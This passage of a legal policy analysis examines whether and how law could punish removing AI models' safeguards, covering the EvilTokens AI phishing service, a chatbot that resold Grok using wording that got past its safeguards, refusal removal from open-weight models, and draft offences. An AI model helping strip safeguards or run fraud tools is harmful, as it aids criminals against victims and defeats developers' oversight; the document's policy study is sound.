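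A British investigation has come closer to a tool offence. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) describes EvilTokens as a do-it-yourself phishing kit aimed at Outlook email accounts. Customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). In return, they got an AI assistant that searched a victim's inbox for payments worth diverting and suggested whom to impersonate. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes.

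In September 2026 the Metropolitan Police arrested two men on suspicion of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud, which is a tool offence under section 7. They released both on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft said that EvilTokens drew on several AI models, and Greig does not report that anyone had stripped their safeguards. But the assistant came with ready-made requests for finding a company's "money movers" and its supplier invoices, so a court could find that whoever wrote the surrounding software had designed it for fraud, even if every model underneath was an ordinary one.

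Such software may often be a better target than the model. 10a Labs examined hacking applications built on uncensored models and found that their malicious features came from the application, not from further changes to the weights. Sometimes there is no modified model. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes a chatbot that promised cybercriminals "no filters, no guardrails". Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that the service was reselling access to Grok, using wording that got past Grok's safeguards.

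Police and courts elsewhere have pursued people who sell criminal kits. Microsoft reports arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 over a phishing service that had added an AI feature. In February 2026 an Egyptian court jailed, for two to three years, members of a group that sold phishing kits, though Microsoft does not class that case as AI abuse. These actions all concerned services or kits sold for crime, so they did not test whether a downloadable model becomes an article for fraud or hacking because somebody has removed its refusals.

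### A model that never learned the dangerous material

Developers can also limit a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. If a company removes everything about cyberattacks from a language model's training data and then publishes the weights, the model will be worse at hacking as a result, even if it never refuses a request.

Removing refusals cannot restore knowledge that the model lacks, so a person who wants to restore it has to train the model on cyberattack material. This looks more like giving the model a purpose than removing refusals does, since the person has chosen a subject and made the model better at it. But a security firm might do the same to test its clients' networks, so the training shows that someone wanted a model that was good at hacking techniques, but not that they wanted to commit a crime.

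Abuse images differ from hacking code because producing the image is itself the crime. A person who trains a model to make them has therefore chosen a criminal purpose, apart from the few people with official permission or another defence. Whether code for breaking into a network is criminal depends on whose network it is and whether the owner agreed. The distinction between purpose and permissiveness is therefore clear for abuse images, but some hacking cases fall in between, because altering a model can add a dangerous ability without showing what the ability is for.

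Section 3A would treat someone who retrains such a model on cyberattack material much like the researcher and the seller. Anyone who adapted the model intending someone to hack with it would be guilty, while the liability of a supplier without that intention would again depend on the meaning of "likely". Retraining would matter more under the Budapest Convention, whose test is what a program was primarily designed or adapted to do, but a security firm would still have a good argument against liability.

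A test based on alteration is also a poor measure of danger. Even without the missing material, a capable new model might be better at hacking than an older model whose refusals somebody has removed. Someone who downloads the new model unaltered would then have the more dangerous program, but would commit no offence unless they intended to misuse it.

### Results of the six cases

All the results below are inferences. The two that depend on section 46A assume that section 72 of the 2026 Act is in force.

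| Person | Closest offence | Doubtful element | Evidence that would decide it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an unmodified general image model | Possessing a CSA image-generator, section 46A | Whether anybody made or adapted it for abuse images | Saved requests or other material he prepared for making them | Not guilty |
| Keeps an adapter trained to depict child abuse and never runs it | Possessing a CSA image-generator, section 46A | Whether he knew or had cause to suspect what it was | Download page, searches, payments and messages | Guilty unless he proves a defence |
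| Publishes an adult-content model that others misuse | Supplying a nudification tool, section 66I | Whether a reasonable person would think he supplied it for fake images of real people | Sample pictures, instructions, advertising and his response to complaints | Not guilty if the page promotes only fictional adults |
| Publishes a language model without refusals and states no purpose | Supplying an article likely to be used for hacking, section 3A(2) | What he believed, and what "likely" means | Messages, choice of audience and warnings he received | Probably not guilty |
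| Sells the same model on a crime forum | Offering an article for use in fraud, section 7 of the Fraud Act | Whether hosted access counts as an article | The advert, conversations with buyers and what they received | Guilty if he offers the file, less certain if he offers only access |
| Downloads the same model out of curiosity | Possessing an article for use in fraud, section 6 of the Fraud Act | Whether he intends to use it for fraud | Requests to the model, lists of victims and messages he sent | Not guilty |

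## Ways to draft an offence aimed at safeguard removal

English law has no offence of removing a model's safeguards, and a researcher who removes them and publishes the modified model probably commits no crime. A legislature could change this by criminalising the removal itself, removal or supply for a criminal purpose, possession of any model above a certain level of ability, or acting without a licence.

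Five actors serve as test cases for these designs. A safety researcher removes the refusals from an open-weight language model to measure how easily others could do it. A novelist does the same on her own laptop because the model keeps refusing to help with a poisoning scene. A hospital fine-tunes a model on its medical notes, which also makes the model more likely to discuss lethal doses. A website stores models that its users upload. A man sells criminals a model with its safeguards removed.

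### Punishing the removal itself

The closest British precedent concerns mobile phones. Every handset has its own identifying number, which a network can use to block the phone after a theft. A thief can get round the block by changing the number, so the UK Parliament's *Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002* makes it an offence to change the number or interfere with how it works. An amendment made it an offence to offer or agree to do so. The maximum sentence is five years. When the Act was passed, Pinsent Masons reported that it was meant to reduce the trade in stolen phones, alongside an industry plan for a database of them.

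The prosecution does not have to prove a criminal purpose. Someone who changes the number on his own phone out of curiosity is guilty unless he is the manufacturer or has the manufacturer's written consent. The official notes to the *Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Bill* defended this by claiming there is "no legitimate reason" for changing the numbers.

A similar clause for AI might read: "A person commits an offence if he alters an AI model so as to remove or weaken its safeguards, unless he is its developer or has the developer's written consent." This would cover the researcher and the novelist, although neither means any harm. It would also cover the hospital if accidental weakening counts, because fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. It would not cover the website, which does not alter any model.

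The seller would also not be guilty if he sold a model that somebody else had altered. The 2002 Act likewise does not punish people for having or selling a phone whose number another person has changed. A removal offence copied from it would therefore convict up to three harmless people and might acquit the seller, who is the only criminal.

The exception for the developer's written consent also causes a problem with open-weight models, many of which come with licences that let anyone modify them. If such a licence counts as consent, the offence hardly applies to those models. If it doesn't, companies decide whose alterations are criminal, and they are least likely to give consent to researchers looking for embarrassing faults.

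Some safeguards also deserve to be removed. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A clause protecting every refusal a developer builds in would protect political censorship too. It is much easier to legislate for a phone's identifying number, which has one function, than for a model's refusals.

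### The American dispute over AI research

American copyright law shows how researchers fare when a ban on removing protections depends on exemptions. Section 1201 of title 17, under which prosecutors charged ElcomSoft for selling its program, also bans breaking digital locks on copyright works. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions. According to the 2024 rule, applicants must provide evidence that the ban is harming lawful uses, or is likely to.

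The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) lists generative AI research as a separate class among the requests in that round. Supporters wanted an exemption for people who bypass a model's protections to study its trustworthiness, for example by testing it for bias. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Office refused the request in October 2024. *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (Ritti, 2024) quotes the Office's view that section 1201 was "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies".

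The refusal did not make AI safety testing illegal. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, said that trustworthiness research probably does not involve breaking a digital lock in the sense the law forbids. A researcher who persuades a chatbot to answer a forbidden question may not have accessed any copyrighted work protected by a lock. But some legal uncertainty remains, which is hard for a researcher without a lawyer to assess. An exemption from section 1201 also would not have stopped a company from closing the researcher's account.

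The Office has made no new decision on the request since then. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In October 2026 the Office proposed renewing all but one of the existing exemptions and grouped the requests for new or wider ones into ten classes. The first comments on these classes are due on 7 December 2026. The announcement does not say whether any class covers AI research.

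Anyone drafting a removal offence could avoid this uncertainty by putting a permanent research defence in the statute. A defence limited to universities would exclude many of the independent researchers who find faults in software, so it would be better to base the defence on the activity rather than on who employs the researcher.

### Requiring a criminal purpose

The 2002 Act treats the equipment for changing a phone's number differently from the change itself. Section 2 covers "anything which may be used" to make the change, which could include an ordinary laptop and cable. Because that wording is so broad, the prosecution must prove that the possessor intends to use the equipment unlawfully or let someone else do so. A supplier commits an offence only if they know or believe that the recipient intends to use it unlawfully. Parliament had already used similar wording in the *Telecommunications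 (Fraud) Act 1997*, which covers things people use to obtain phone services dishonestly.

The draft clause for this design could be: "A person commits an offence if he removes an AI model's safeguards intending someone to use it for a listed crime, or supplies a safeguard-stripped model knowing or believing that the recipient intends to use it for one." The seller is guilty, and his advert would usually prove it. The researcher, the novelist and the hospital are not guilty, because they neither intend a crime nor believe that anyone they supply intends one. The website would be at risk only if it knew or believed that a particular user planned a crime and still let them download the model.

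Requiring a belief about the particular recipient avoids the main difficulty with section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act. If 15,000 people download a researcher's model, he may be certain that a few of them are hackers without believing this of any particular person. His liability under section 3A depends on what "likely" means, but under the 2002 Act's wording he is not guilty. If he posts the model on a forum for fraudsters, he would find it hard to deny knowing what its users want it for.

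The drawback is that the offence also fails to cover a hobbyist who removes the safeguards without caring who will download the result. A legislature could cover him by making recklessness enough, meaning that he knew of an unreasonable risk and took it. That would bring back some of the researcher's worries, because a jury would have to decide whether publishing was reasonable.

The other objection is that existing law already covers most of this conduct. The Fraud Act, for example, covers the seller if he offers the file for use in fraud. A new offence would reach further in two cases: where the listed crime has no tool offence, and where customers get only hosted access and so may not receive an "article". Parliament could close the second gap without mentioning safeguards, by adding services to the existing definitions as it did for CSA image-generators.

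### Banning possession above a capability threshold

Two American bills would restrict models because of what they can do or where they come from, whatever the user's purpose. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) summarises this as AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

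The ban also extends to less capable systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article by Del Schlangen, quotes the bill's list of six "precursor" characteristics, any one of which would make it unlawful to "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors had said that today's models can do both, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw AI the leading companies already have.

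The proposal summarised in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would extend criminal liability to reckless violations, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The summary compares the prison terms with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a nuclear weapon has no civilian use, while the ability to speed up AI research also helps people write ordinary software.

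The bill has little chance of passing soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In November, Casar called for the next Congress to take up a narrower bill aimed at AI that builds better AI.

A threshold offence for ordinary criminal law might read: "A person commits an offence if he possesses an AI model that can perform a listed dangerous task and he knows that it can or is reckless about whether it can." The researcher, the novelist, the hospital and the seller are all guilty if the model is above the threshold and they know it, as is a website that knows what it is storing, unless it has an exemption. None of them, including the seller, is guilty if the model is below the threshold. The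 nearest British precedent is the ban on prohibited firearms such as machine guns, but far fewer people need those for work than need AI models.

This design does not really target safeguard removal. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, so removing its refusals need not add any ability. The sponsors' summary deals with this by covering a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the prohibited abilities. As with the gun kits, whether the law applied would then depend on how little work the modification takes. Since people can quickly remove refusals from most open-weight models, a dangerous model would already be illegal before anyone altered it.

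Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would ban importing AI technology developed or produced in China. The ban has no capability threshold and would start 180 days after the bill became law. Wilful violations would carry the penalties for export-control offences, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. The bill does not define importing, but 404 Media reads it as covering anyone who knowingly downloads a Chinese model.

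A model's origin is usually easier to prove than its capabilities, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Under the bill, the hospital could commit an offence by downloading a Chinese model to summarise patients' notes. The bill would still let the seller import a more dangerous model from France, though he would be guilty of offences under other laws. Because the bill has no possession offence, someone who downloaded the same Chinese model before the ban started could keep it. The bill also leaves unclear whether a Chinese model retrained by an American company still counts as Chinese.

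Separate provisions would forbid Americans from intentionally doing AI research with Chinese institutions, and individuals could be fined up to $1 million. TechSpot pointed out that the ban on transferring research might affect people who only publish their work. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows no progress since the bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### Making it a crime to act without a licence

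Under a licensing scheme, officials decide who may do something dangerous, and the criminal court decides only whether the accused had permission. A clause might read: "A person commits an offence if he removes the safeguards of a designated AI model, or supplies such a model without them, and has no licence to do so." Britain already licenses many guns through police certificates, and the planned permissions for testing CSA image-generators follow the same idea.

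The Sanders and Casar bill combines its ban with licensing. Work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations would stop until a new federal department had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell these systems. Training computation is easier to check from a company's records than capability, but it would be a poor test for altered models, because removing refusals takes so little computation that the total is almost the same for the original and the altered copy.

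Another Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they take part in a federal testing programme. This is close to licensing, but the penalty is a fine of at least $1 million a day rather than prison. Legisletter's *S. 2938* records that the bill has not had a floor debate.

Under the clause above, the seller is guilty, and the prosecution does not have to prove what he expected his customers to do. The hospital can apply for a licence and has staff to fill in the forms. A safety researcher at a large laboratory can do the same, but an independent one may wait months or never qualify. The novelist probably won't know the licence exists. Parliament could exempt alterations that people don't share, which would protect her but would also let criminals alter their own copies.

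Licensing works best when there are few applicants, but here a regulator would have to deal with hundreds of hobbyists, many of them anonymous or abroad. The regulator would receive far fewer applications if ministers designated only models that pose a specific danger, such as the ability to explain in detail how to make biological weapons, but somebody would first have to test models for that danger.

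The table assumes that the statutes have no special exemptions and that the website knows what it is storing.

| Person | Removal offence | Criminal-purpose offence | Threshold offence | Licensing offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Guilty without the developer's consent | Not guilty | Guilty if the model is above the threshold | Guilty without a licence |
| Novelist | Guilty without the developer's consent | Not guilty | Guilty if the model is above the threshold | Guilty without a licence |
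| Hospital | Guilty if accidental weakening counts | Not guilty | Guilty if the model is above the threshold | Guilty without a licence, if accidental weakening counts |
| Hosting site | Not guilty | Guilty only if it knows or believes a recipient plans a listed crime | Guilty if the model is above the threshold | Guilty without a licence, if hosting counts as supply |
| Seller to criminals | Guilty only if he alters the model or offers to | Guilty | Guilty if the model is above the threshold | Guilty |

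### What the people affected have said

Defenders of open models object most strongly to holding developers responsible for what strangers do with their models. When California considered a safety law for the largest models in 2024, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that no developer can predict every use of a model and that holding the original developer liable would discourage people from sharing their work. This is a good argument against punishing someone who publishes an ordinary model, but a weaker one against punishing someone who alters it for criminals. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told 404 Media that the Hawley bill carried "potentially ruinous penalties for AI researchers and users alike".

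Some people who work in AI support bans. Cappelletti reports that employees of leading companies endorsed the superintelligence bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. If he is right, the usual objection that bans would prevent lawful uses carries much less weight. But his argument concerns extremely capable future systems, so it does not support punishing someone who removes the refusals from a small model.

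Security researchers point out that attackers share their tools whatever the law is, while an honest tester who fears prosecution may stop work. Rapid7's complaint about section 3A also applies to models with their safeguards removed, since a defender may need one to find out what an attacker could do with it.

Child-protection campaigners such as the Internet Watch Foundation and Baroness Kidron want the law to apply before anyone alters a model. Their best argument is that a later prosecution cannot undo the harm to a child whose likeness is already circulating. That argument supports duties on developers more directly than it supports a removal offence, because the person who removes the safeguards may be anonymous and beyond police reach.

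Most evidence of prosecutors' views comes from how they treat related offences. The two Bavarian prosecutors in the German study favoured hosted models, and the Crown Prosecution Service normally charges only the main crime when hacking forms part of it. A court learns more about what the defendant did from a conviction for the harm itself than from one for altering a file. A removal offence would be most useful to prosecutors when they find an altered model but no evidence of a plan, which is also when they are most likely to charge an innocent person.

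### Copied files, foreign suppliers and proof in court

Thousands of models stripped of their safeguards would already be in circulation when any new offence came into force. An offence of removing safeguards could not punish people who had altered models before then, because human rights law forbids retrospective offences. Supply and possession offences could cover later downloads and the copies people kept.

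When Parliament banned most handguns in 1997, existing owners handed in more than 160,000 of them and received compensation. The police could count and destroy those guns. A grace period for deleting models would be fair to honest owners, but the police could not check whether someone who deleted a model had another copy on a memory stick, so they would not know how many copies remained.

Websites can recognise an exact copy of a banned file from its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Compressing the weights or changing a few of them produces a different hash. Most of the repackaged models that 10a Labs counted were compressed versions, so a list of banned hashes would miss new ones until somebody added their hashes. Comparing the weights can reveal that one model derives from another, but that takes more work and does not prove why somebody altered the model.

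Foreign suppliers are hard to prosecute because extradition usually requires the conduct to be a serious offence in both countries. The Budapest Convention makes extradition easier for hacking tools, since its members have agreed to treat supplying them as an extraditable offence. No such treaty would cover a new offence of removing safeguards. Authorities might achieve more by dealing with companies the supplier depends on. For example, pressure from payment companies led Civitai to ban models of real people.

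Proving that somebody removed safeguards is fairly simple if the original model is still available. An expert can send both versions the same 100 harmful requests. If the original refuses 95 and the altered one refuses four, a jury will have little difficulty finding that safeguards were removed. The hospital's model might refuse 80, and a statute would have to specify whether that counts as weakening. The test is riskier for image models, because a successful request for an abuse image creates one.

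Proving capability is harder, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose a model completes a banned hacking task in 3% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 3% for one attempt, 26% for ten and 95% for a hundred. The prosecution's expert could run the test a hundred times and conclude that the model can do the task, while the defence's expert runs it ten times and sees only failures. A threshold offence would therefore need to specify the number of attempts and the required success rate.

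The statute would also have to specify what equipment the prosecution may add to a model when proving what it can do. A language model connected to a web browser and hacking programs can do things that the same weights cannot do alone. If the prosecution can add any equipment it likes, it may prove what a skilled engineer could build rather than what the accused possessed.

### Duties on websites and developers

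Regulators can deal with some of these problems without criminalising anyone. They could require hosting sites to label models whose safeguards have been removed, investigate complaints and remove models adapted for crime. Australia's regulator has already persuaded Hugging Face to require uploaders to take steps against some kinds of misuse.

A few popular models and prolific uploaders account for much of the supply, so a site could examine those first without checking every file. Some users would move elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban, but fewer people would come across the models by accident on a site with fewer visitors.

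A duty on sites, like an offence, has to distinguish models that are merely permissive from those meant for crime. If a site must remove every model whose safeguards have been stripped, novelists lose a lawful tool and researchers lose a way to share results. A labelling requirement would burden them little. Removal is easier to defend when a model's description, examples or training show that somebody adapted it for a crime.

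Duties on developers apply before the weights become public. A regulator could require a company to test how easily someone can remove the safeguards, and to leave especially dangerous material out of the training data if refusals alone are too easy to remove. This would reduce the danger even from people who ignore the criminal law. In 2024 California's legislature passed a broadly similar bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from altered copies. The governor vetoed it, partly because a law aimed only at the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

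Voluntary standards are the mildest option. Common Dreams describes another American proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. Guidelines can help a careful hospital decide what to test after fine-tuning, but they won't stop a seller who supplies criminals. That seller will also ignore a regulator's labelling rules, so duties on companies can replace a general offence of removing safeguards but not the offences that punish supply to criminals.
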